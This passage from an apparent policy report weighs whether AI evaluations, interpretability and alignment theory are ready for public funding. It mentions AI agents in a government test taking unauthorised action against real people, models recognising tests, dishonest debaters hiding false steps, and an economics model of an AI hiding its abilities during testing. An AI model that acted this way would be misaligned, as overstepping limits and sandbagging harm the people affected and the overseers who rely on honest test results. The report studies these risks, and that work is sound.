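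American demand is less certain. Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors could make outside audits more routine, although a registry alone only lists auditors that companies could hire. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an outside auditor. A company that dismissed its auditor would face no legal penalty under the accord. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor such promises.

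CAISSI's own remit has proved fragile. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had voted in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, which is an early step in passing a law.

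The centre does have defenders. Members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give it more money. OpenAI doesn't depend on the field's philanthropic funders, but it has an interest in how the centre tests its models, so a foundation shouldn't rely on OpenAI's support alone.

Evaluations meet the constituency test in Britain, where AISI has a remit, a budget and allies in industry. They probably also meet it in the EU, where the law requires testing. They only partly meet it in the United States.

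### Would a hand-off fix weak methods in place?

One worry is that demand for evaluations has grown faster than the science behind them. OpenAI could drop SWE-bench Verified by publishing a post, but a regulator that had written the test into its rules would have had to hold a consultation and amend them. Meanwhile, companies would have kept training models to do well on it, and auditors would have had little reason to question a test their clients paid them to run. NAAIMES warns that automation already pushes evaluators towards tasks a machine can mark, and a legal requirement would strengthen that pressure.

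The more hopeful view is that the methods will mature in public bodies. AISI can test models before release, and companies let it switch off safety filters that would hide what a model can do. Few non-profits have this access, and many academics have no access at all. AISI also published its findings on cheating, although they cast doubt on its own kind of work. Public bodies can also write guidance together, as the ten members have done.

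The hopeful view seems right about AISI, but it depends on a public body that does research and publishes it. CAISI worked with AISI on a joint assessment in July 2026 but had stopped publishing by November. A general standards agency may also have other priorities. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that NIST's new evaluation programme will start with quantum science, genomics and public safety.

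Legislators can reduce the danger by setting quality requirements for tests and letting evaluators choose which tests to use. The EU code mostly does this. A rule that named particular benchmarks would do what the sceptics fear, especially in a field where the best score on a benchmark can more than triple in eight months.

### What to hand over and what to keep

| Evaluation work | State of the methods | Who should pay for now |
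|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | Shared guidance and common software | Public bodies |
| Agent tests, including hacking | Useful, but cheating distorts scores | Public bodies, with money for reading transcripts |
| Safeguard tests | A successful attack is easy to confirm, a failed one proves little | Public bodies and AI companies |
| Uplift studies | Controlled trials are well understood but expensive | Public bodies |
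| Propensity tests | Models may recognise the test | Philanthropy and public bodies together |
| Independent checks on testers | Small audits, with no steady buyer | Philanthropy |

Governments have their own reasons to fund the first four because the results bear on security, and a foundation could start withdrawing from them in Britain. It should do so gradually, since public bodies still learn from outside groups such as METR. Propensity tests are closer to the central problem of alignment research, and a security ministry could easily neglect them.

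Independent checks should stay with philanthropy the longest. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review METR's post. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information, and the review did not change its conclusions. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

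Government evaluations need checking too. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, as AISI later disclosed. A ministry is unlikely to pay generously for audits of its own institute, and AI companies have an obvious conflict of interest. Foundations can pay researchers to repeat government tests, audit popular benchmarks and publish their findings without asking anyone's permission. They would also need to secure access to the models, because an evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill isn't fully independent, whoever funds the work.

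## Does interpretability meet the criteria?

Interpretability might show whether a model behaves well in a test only because it has recognised the test, something that can't be learned from its answers alone. The US government has specifically asked for interpretability research and opened a programme to fund it. But researchers disagree about which of their methods work, and some have recently changed their minds about what the field should aim for.

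### How researchers look inside a model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which adds something to the numbers. The numbers at any point are the model's activations. The weights, which are learned in training, determine what each layer adds. A single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name.

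Probing is the simplest way to read activations. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, such as requests from users who mean harm, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. A linear probe calculates:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values the probe learns, and p is the estimated chance that the property is present. Probes take little compute, but they only find properties that someone has labeled. They also can't show that the model uses the information they detect.

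Sparse autoencoders are supposed to work without labels. Many researchers think that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and that only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of such directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a small number of them. Its training minimises:

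‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations ĥ. The second penalises using many features at once. Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name it.

Circuit tracing follows how features in early layers influence features in later ones to produce a diagram leading from the question to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an earlier Anthropic study, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical article on Hugging Face, notes that the study traced hidden steps of reasoning and the planning of rhymes.

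Other researchers try to split a model's weights into parts that each do one job, because activations only show what the model did with particular texts. Some compare copies of a model saved during training to see when an ability appears. Timaeus has used singular learning theory for this. Researchers have mostly tried these approaches on small models.

### Turning a spider into an ant

A striking recent result comes from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To finish it, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

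They looked for the missing word with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations there would change the activations in the final layer, for the current token and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They then multiplied the activations at layer ℓ by J_ℓ and applied the model's usual last step, which turns activations into words. This produces a ranked list of words the model tends to say, sooner or later, when in that state. Averaging over many prompts helps separate what the model could say from what it is about to say. For the spider prompt, "spider" appeared on the list in the middle layers.

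That alone wouldn't show that the model was using the concept, so they swapped it for another. Each word on the list has its own direction in the activations. If the activations had a strength of 5 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", the swap would exchange those two values and leave everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 factual prompts that each had one hidden step, replacing the hidden concept with a random one from the same category. The new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to have used the concept before it had an answer. This is evidence against the swap working only because the direction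 for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

In a further experiment with 90 prompts, they identified each hidden concept by a different method and split it in two. One part, which they call the J-space component, can be built from a few lens directions. It usually made up only 10% to 15% of the concept's variance, but it had most of the effect:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed as predicted |
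|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still speak fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

The lens only covers concepts that are a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. In another set of 192 swaps, which applied the same change to several different questions, 76 worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength. Country names worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers somewhere else, or the lens may miss them.

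Others can check part of this because Neuronpedia, a public website, provides readouts for open models. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compared the findings with the theory of human consciousness that inspired them and found several close similarities. They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the Anthropic researchers, and the report changed partly in response. Their criticism is useful, but they did not independently repeat the experiments.

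### The case against sparse autoencoders

For a few years sparse autoencoders were the field's most popular method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) lists their weaknesses. One is that the activations they rebuild lose a lot of information. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Another is that researchers have not agreed on what a feature is, so it is hard to tell when an autoencoder has found the right ones.

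Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested whether the method was useful in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tried them on prompts unlike those in the training data. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also needed less compute. Other attempts to use autoencoders had also failed, including one to make a model forget things, and the team gave basic research on them a lower priority.

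Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders in conditions that might have favoured them, such as scarce data or wrong labels. On average across their datasets, the autoencoders performed worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, in every condition. Adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary detectors gave no consistent improvement either. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising early results kept disappearing when they found a stronger baseline, and that they had wanted the method to succeed.

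These two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Both also tested detection of properties that someone had already labelled, which is what probes are for. A defender could reply that autoencoders are really for discovering concepts nobody had thought of.

A later test by a separate group makes this reply harder to accept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew exactly what an autoencoder should find. The autoencoder recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a structure that suits the method better, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

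### Do researchers agree on what they are doing?

Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. Some use it for reconstructing the steps by which a model reaches an answer. Others use it for any study of a model's internals, or for the community that grew up around a few AI companies and online forums. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a study is central to the field or off-topic.

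The disagreement about aims is more serious. In late 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. The team says researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and develop new ones only when these fail. Nanda, who leads the team, was once among the best-known advocates of the more ambitious programme. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks its most ambitious version is probably dead.

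*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post, makes the most direct objection. It argues that interpretability methods take more resources than simple ones, so if researchers judge everything by scores on practical tasks, work that explains a model without improving a score will disappear. The pragmatists can reply that without such scores researchers easily fool themselves, as the autoencoder researchers nearly did. This reply is convincing for methods that people want to use soon, but weaker for basic science, where nobody can say in advance which explanation will be useful.

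Still, the field agrees on more than this suggests. Sharkey and colleagues, who come from rival companies, universities and non-profits, wrote a single list of open problems together. Both sides also accept experiments that change something inside a model and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Nearly everyone would count the spider experiment as evidence of some kind.

The third sign of settled methods is a dispute that evidence ended. The autoencoder dispute also comes close to this, since people who had hoped the method would work accepted that it had failed their tests. But the evidence only settled whether autoencoders beat probes at particular jobs. Interpretability researchers haven't yet agreed on whether better detection or better understanding counts as progress, while Kuhn's electricians could at least agree on which questions experiments would answer. Interpretability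 only just **partly meets** the settled-methods test.

### Have the results been useful?

Interpretability meets the first part of the results test, since an outsider could explain the field's problem in a few sentences. The second part requires finding goals that researchers set a year ago and checking whether they met them. This is much harder, because lists of open problems have no target dates and most papers introduce a new method along with examples chosen to demonstrate it.

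The field has some shared tests. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025 scores methods on whether they locate the right parts of a model. It found that autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw activations on one of the benchmark's two main tasks. Such benchmarks let outsiders follow progress each year, but a higher score matters only if the method also helps someone control or trust a model.

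Simple methods often do nearly as well as complicated ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens, an older tool that skips the averaging step, captured much of the same structure somewhat less reliably. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet knew it was being evaluated, in which simple steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) worked better than more complex methods. These results are useful to a company that wants a working tool, but they weaken the field's case for funding to build elaborate ones.

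Anthropic's work on this question is also the best evidence that laboratories use interpretability when they assess a model. Gurnee and colleagues extended it, finding that the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during some alignment tests. Removing those concepts could bring out harmful tendencies that were otherwise hidden. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick", though this was a fairly easy case because the researchers already knew about the bad behaviour.

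The Claude models in that study had all been on sale for months when it was published. A company can learn about its next model from such work, but there seems to be no public case of a company holding back a release because of interpretability findings. A few such cases, with enough detail for outsiders to check, would improve the field's standing with officials more than another benchmark would. Interpretability **partly meets** the results test.

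### Who could lead publicly funded projects?

Wiblin says that interpretability has grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds, across companies, universities and non-profits. If there are 300 and a quarter of them could lead a project, which is only a guess, that would be 75 people, some of whom work for AI companies. On the assumptions used earlier, a $10 million grant programme needs about 55 project leaders and 20 reviewers. The field might just manage one of that size, but a $50 million programme would be far too large.

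The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a rough idea of where experienced people work. Of the first 25 names, five were at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, seven at universities, and 13 at non-profits or small companies. Six of those 13 were at Apollo Research, which led the paper, so the list probably overstates the share in non-profits. Even so, universities employ a small share of the experienced people in a field that public agencies fund mostly through universities.

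The companies' share of the most prominent work is larger than five in 25. Anthropic and DeepMind employ some of the best-known teams, and only a company can study its own unreleased models. Companies already pay for interpretability without government help. There is still a case for public funding, because companies decide which results to publish and have a commercial interest in showing that their models are safe. Public money would mainly pay for independent researchers who can check the companies' work.

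Conferences are a reasonable source of reviewers. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. It also hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and NeurIPS hosted another in 2025. Researchers who have never built an autoencoder can tell whether a study used a strong baseline.

It is less clear that the field can replace its researchers without donors. Newcomers clearly outnumber leavers, and doctoral students can do useful work on small open models without much computing. However, many people entered through MATS and similar fellowships funded by philanthropists, and the criterion does not count them. For a programme of around $10 million a year, the field **partly meets** the workforce criterion.

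### What followed the AI Action Plan

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told DARPA to lead a programme with NSF and the standards agency's AI centre "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The result is AI Forge. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's June guide for applicants, lists the research challenges, which the agency drew partly from a workshop that January with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

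DARPA argues that private industry neglects such problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This argument fits interpretability less well than the programme's other subjects, because AI companies already spend so much on it. But DARPA thinks that most current methods only find correlations, and it wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. It also worries that fluent but wrong automated explanations could lead operators to trust a system too much.

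Funding has been slow. In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the site that handles applications, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, apparently for each project, with awards lasting 12 months and computing costs on top. AI Forge would have to fund 24 projects at that cap to match the £27 million of Britain's Alignment Project, and interpretability is only one of its subjects.

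The rules also exclude much of the field. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, though non-profits can join as partners. Each institution may submit one proposal per round, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Of the 25 researchers counted above, only six worked at American universities, and those six were at just three universities, so they could have led at most three proposals a round. The one-proposal limit spreads the money beyond the famous departments, which may be deliberate.

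The programme's geographic spread could help the field politically. Its participants include universities in North Dakota, Arkansas and Texas as well as MIT and Harvard, so members of Congress from both parties would have a local reason to defend it. Universities, though, have no such reason until they receive grants. The listed sponsors also include the Army, Navy, Air Force and intelligence agencies, none of which depends on the field's donors.

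Their interest may not last, because defence officials want systems they can trust and might get them in other ways. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that a system's conclusions come with logical proofs. If that works, the military would have less need for researchers who explain ordinary models after the fact. AI Forge's priorities are also shifting. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows a revised list in which two interpretability challenges, on predicting failures and establishing their causes, have replaced the original five.

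Outside defence, demand is broader but vaguer. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and UKRI counts explainable AI among its priorities. Neither necessarily requires research on how large language models work internally, since a lender can use a simpler model that is easier to explain. The constituency test is **partly met**, because public bodies now have interpretability in their remit but nobody has yet had to defend its budget.

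### What could a public funder take over now?

A peer-review panel could already judge careful comparisons of probes, autoencoders and simpler baselines on open models. It could also judge new benchmarks, attempts to reproduce companies' findings, and studies of how abilities form in small models during training. Reviewers can judge these projects by the ordinary standards of machine learning, without taking sides on what "mechanistic" means. NSF has some experience here, as it gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers run experiments inside large open models. A foundation could begin to taper its support once panels have funded a few rounds of this work.

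A programme manager suits the more speculative methods, such as splitting weights into meaningful parts, automating explanations, or tracing why an AI agent took a long series of actions. Panels would probably disagree about whether these are sound, but a manager can set a milestone that sceptics would accept. For example, a team might have to predict, before anyone runs the test, how a model will behave on new inputs once its internals are changed. AI Forge's 12-month awards seem too short for most of this work, and they would cover only a fraction of a doctorate.

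Research on companies' newest models requires access that a grant alone can't provide. DARPA is trying to bring AI companies and universities together, and promises researchers access to frontier models in its guide. But the first round works through the cloud, and applicants estimate how much computing or how many "model credits" they need. Credits normally let a researcher send prompts to a model and read its replies. Interpretability researchers also need to read and change the model's activations, and the published rules don't specify whether they will be able to. One of the original challenges avoided the problem by asking teams to explain failures "without access to model internals", which isn't interpretability in the usual sense.

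A government institute is better placed than outside researchers to negotiate access to the activations of companies' models. AISI already tests models before release, so it could next ask to read their activations. Companies may resist, because activations can reveal much about how a model works. Until some institute succeeds, outsiders will have to test interpretability methods on open models and rely on companies' own accounts of the systems that matter most.

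Philanthropists should probably keep paying for ambitious interpretability work that doesn't promise better scores soon. DeepMind has turned away from it, a review panel may mark it down, and DARPA wants tools that operators can use. A foundation that stopped funding it now would leave it mostly to Anthropic and a few small non-profits.

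## Do agent foundations and other alignment theory meet the criteria?

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed systems, run few experiments, and no regulator or ministry is waiting for their results. Other theorists apply established disciplines to alignment, mainly complexity theory, learning theory and economics, and public agencies already pay for some of this work. The two kinds of theory do very differently on the four tests.

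### Putting odds on unproved mathematics

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. If a theorem follows from the axioms, anyone who accepts the axioms must give it a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof. This doesn't help a person or machine with limited time decide how far to trust a claim they can't yet prove.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed logical induction as a solution in 2016, in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. They treat the problem as a market in which each mathematical claim has a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true. The contract's price is the reasoner's current probability for the claim. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast computer program could follow. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader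 can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose each claim has the form "this digit of π is a 7", for a digit too far along for anyone to have calculated, and the reasoner prices every contract at 30 cents. A trader who sells 100 contracts collects $30 and will probably pay out about $10 later. Since the trader could repeat this forever, the prices have to move towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits. The reasoner learns the right odds long before it can work out the digits.

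Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that does this, but it is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, so we can't tell from them how long the price would take to get close to 10 cents.

### Reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner

Garrabrant and Abram Demski later described a wider set of problems under the name embedded agency. Textbook models place an agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, other things in the world can alter it, and it may have to reason about its own program.

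Self-reference causes trouble even in a trivial choice. Suppose a program can read its own code and can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of what it would get in each case, then takes the larger amount. If it finds a proof that "if I take the $10, I get nothing", it takes the $5. The statement is then true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, and the program didn't take the $10. Löb's theorem says, roughly, that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The program may therefore find this proof and take the smaller amount.

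Researchers know ways to block this mistake, but they have not agreed on a general account of what "if I had done otherwise" means for such a program. The question could matter for alignment if AI systems rewrite their own code or design their successors, since people would want to know whether the new systems would keep the same goals.

### MIRI's exit and the researchers who remain

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, and private donors paid for it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked outside academics to review MIRI's papers. The reviews were lukewarm, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a modest $500,000. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction. The praise came from only one reviewer, but it suggests that a strong enough result can persuade someone outside the field.

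By then MIRI was already turning to more engineering-heavy research, and it later made policy and public communication its priority. Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the change. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), MIRI had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and its research ambitions had shrunk.

The agent foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He wrote that the decision, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. A member of MIRI's communications team said, in answer to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

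Garrabrant and others from the team planned to continue as independent researchers. Vanessa Kosoy, whose ARIA project has closed, leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which is developing a learning theory of agents. Resolution, which former AISI staff helped found, lists agent foundations among the areas it may cover. As a rough guess, a few dozen people work full-time on agent foundations, out of about 600 in technical AI safety.

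### Can a weak judge supervise a strong system?

Theorists from established disciplines have mostly worked on more specific questions, such as how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. They hoped the judge could recognise a flaw that one debater pointed out, even if the judge could never have found it alone. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, supports this in principle. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described a serious weakness in debate. A dishonest debater can hide a false step in an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find it either.

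*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers the latest answer to this problem. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Her opponent, Bob, can either dispute one of them or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. In the paper's example, Alice defends a claim by saying that most published papers on the topic support it.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her but fewer than half do, then at most 49 support her and at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. But if she says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single false claim would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses.

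The debate then repeats on the paper Bob picked, which Alice must defend in the same way. After three such steps, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 (4 × 4 × 4) chance of catching a false claim, so about 300 runs would catch it with 99% probability. Checking every piece of evidence would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that only asks the human for verdicts can do substantially better, so a substantial improvement would require dropping that restriction.

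This work treats the human's verdicts as reliable and assumes that both debaters know the rules the judge follows. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether debaters could learn the right answers from the verdicts, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In one of their examples, two opponents who each play well by a standard measure get half the answers wrong, however long they continue, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. In another, debaters can do no better than guess when a third of the judge's verdicts are corrupted.

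### Does the theory bear on real systems?

Some people who favour theory also have doubts about alignment theory. MIRI's research leaders concluded that none of its approaches was promising enough to concentrate on. Resolution's founders, who strongly favour theory, say that no theory non-profit has yet affected how companies train their largest models. Lechner and colleagues criticise earlier work on debate for assuming that an AI's advantage over people is raw computing power, when it is more likely to be what the AI has learned from data.

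This criticism applies more to agent foundations than to the theory of debate. Companies could train models by debate, and some researchers have tested it with language models. Nobody could run a logical inductor on a useful problem, and the textbook models assume that engineers write a system's goals into its code, which they don't do with neural networks.

The value of agent foundations depends a lot on whether agency has a simple mathematical core. Computation has one. Alan Turing described an ideal computing machine in 1936, and his results apply to every computer built since. If reasoning and goals are like that, we could learn a lot about AI systems that don't exist yet from theorems about ideal agents. If they are more like health or intelligence, with many loosely related parts, the theorems may not apply to anything that anyone will build. Nobody has a good way to settle this in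 advance, which is partly why the argument has lasted so long.

Defenders reply that theory has to come first because some systems will be too capable to test safely. Models already recognise some tests, and one failure in a powerful enough system might be impossible to undo. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, told AISI that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". A system that searches hard for ways to get a high score will find gaps that testers missed. A proof also covers cases that nobody thought of, as long as its assumptions hold.

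In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark makes a similar case for better alignment methods, although he co-founded one of the companies whose approach Resolution criticises. He thinks people can still watch for today's failures and fix them, but that relying on this will become dangerous once AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors.

This is a good argument for having some theory, but it doesn't show that any particular theory is the right one. The proviso about assumptions also matters a lot. Resolution doesn't expect to prove guarantees for neural networks. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then use experiments to bring training closer to those assumptions. Agent foundations has no comparable plan for applying its theorems to trained models. Its best defence is probably that its ideas help other researchers think clearly. One MIRI employee, commenting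 on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This may be true, but it is a former colleague's opinion.

### How alignment theory does on the four tests

Agent foundations doesn't meet the **settled-methods test**. Theorists have the advantage that anyone with the training can check a proof, but a correct theorem can still be about the wrong thing, and researchers in the field disagree about which definitions to start from. Kosoy and Garrabrant, for example, have built quite different mathematical frameworks. Embedded agency supplies a list of problems, but mainly people close to MIRI work from it.

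The theory of debate partly meets this criterion. Its researchers name the same open problems, and they accepted Barnes's objection and changed their protocols. But they are not very independent, since Li and all three co-authors also co-wrote the 2025 protocol they improve on. Lechner's group looks more independent, and it disputes how the others set up the problem.

Both kinds of theory partly pass the **results test**, because an outsider could check them each year against a list of open problems. The outsider could also explain why a solution to a debate problem matters, although experiments on whether debate helps human judges have given mixed results. Agent foundations passes only weakly, because the outsider could count theorems but couldn't show that less of the problem remained.

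Agent foundations fails the **workforce test** even for a small programme. On the earlier assumptions, a $5 million grant programme would need about 27 project leaders, which might be nearly everyone in the field, students included. Newcomers to the field also mostly depend on donors. Nearby theory partly meets the test. It has plenty of professors and doctoral students, many of them paid by universities, but they count only if they keep working on alignment, and most have only just started.

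Agent foundations doesn't meet the **constituency test**. No public body has it in its remit, and there is no sign of an outside group that would defend a budget for it. Related theory partly meets the test, since it falls within AISI's remit and respected computer scientists speak up for it, but no minister has had to defend the spending.

### What a discipline keeps

Theorists could also avoid the need for a separate field by applying to programmes in mathematics, computer science, economics or philosophy. Li and colleagues did this in part. An NSF institute supported one of them, and a Coefficient Giving grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported another. Lechner and colleagues had two grants from Canada's science and engineering agency, while ARIA and Coefficient Giving supported Pathak, who works at CORAL. Public money does reach this research, but both papers also relied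 on the field's main donor, so we can't tell from them how much of the research would continue without that donor.

Economics shows what a discipline does with the problem. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study an AI that may hide its abilities during testing. The right action is θ, the AI takes action a, and its bias is b. The person and the AI get these payoffs:

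person: −(a − θ)²

AI: −(a − θ − b)²

If the right action is 10 and the bias is 2, the AI prefers 12. It can hide an ability but can't fake one. The person tests the AI and then decides which actions to allow.

If more capable AIs are less biased, the person can do as well as if they already knew the AI's ability and bias, because a capable AI gains freedom by showing its ability and has no reason to hide it. If more capable AIs are more biased, an AI that revealed its ability would lose freedom, so testing is useless and the person can do no better than give every AI the same permissions.

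This result is clear and useful, and it raises an awkward question about tests that companies already use. Bergemann and colleagues call their setting oversimplified and say they deliberately leave aside how AI systems produce their behaviour. They spend a few paragraphs on what "AI preferences" might mean, then take those preferences as given. For a researcher in agent foundations, the hard part begins with working out what "AI preferences" means.

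### One proposal in front of a panel

Imagine that a researcher asks an agency's theoretical computer science programme for $900,000 over three years. The project asks when an AI system can safely hand its work to a more capable successor, and it has four parts:

| Part of the proposal | Cost | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the mistakes a learner makes when its supervisor is weaker and sometimes wrong | $350,000 | Fund |
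| Faster approximations to logical induction | $200,000 | Fund if the aims are more precise |
| Games between programs that can read each other's code | $150,000 | Refer to economics |
| What it means for a successor to have the same goals | $200,000 | Decline |

Reviewers would like the first part because it extends known results and they can tell what a proof would look like. They would ask how quickly the approximations in the second part approach the right odds, a fair question that the original work left open. The games would interest them less, but an economics panel might fund them. The fourth part has no theorem to aim for, and a reviewer would reasonably write that the applicant hasn't defined the problem. A philosophy programme might pay for a year's leave to write about it, but probably not for a team.

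The computer science panel would therefore offer about $550,000 for a respectable project on unreliable supervisors. The researcher would probably accept, much as bioengineers once named a disease in their applications to satisfy the National Institutes of Health. But the other three parts were meant to support the fourth, and without it nobody would know whether the theorems are about the right thing.

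Discipline panels still do more than trim proposals. Lechner and colleagues applied their own field's standard questions to a debate protocol that alignment researchers had mostly taken for granted, and so found that cooperation between debaters can work better than competition.

A specialist programme would remove some of these obstacles but not all. In the Alignment Project, shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor, who might help define the fourth part. But according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grantees are normally paid monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones. This suits universities better than tiny non-profits, and it suits work on proofs better than a search for the right definition. Applicants must also be based at an academic institution, non-profit or company, so an independent researcher would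 first have to find a host.

### Which theory did the Alignment Project choose?

The Alignment Project was designed to recruit from established disciplines. AISI's *Our priority research areas* frames its topics as questions for particular disciplines and orders them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) wrote that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory working on safety, including people new to the subject.

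The awards that funders have described fit this plan. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four Canadian projects, each with C$165,000 for a year and a possible second year. One uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents, and another applies statistics to failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. A third studies corrective training, and the fourth uses simulated physics data to examine how models learn. AISI highlights a project at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, in which one component of an AI system proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

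A Stanford project seems closest to agent foundations. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system that poses catastrophic risk. A specialist public funder was willing to pay for work on this large conceptual question, but Van Roy is an established professor, and his model starts from training, which machine learning reviewers understand.

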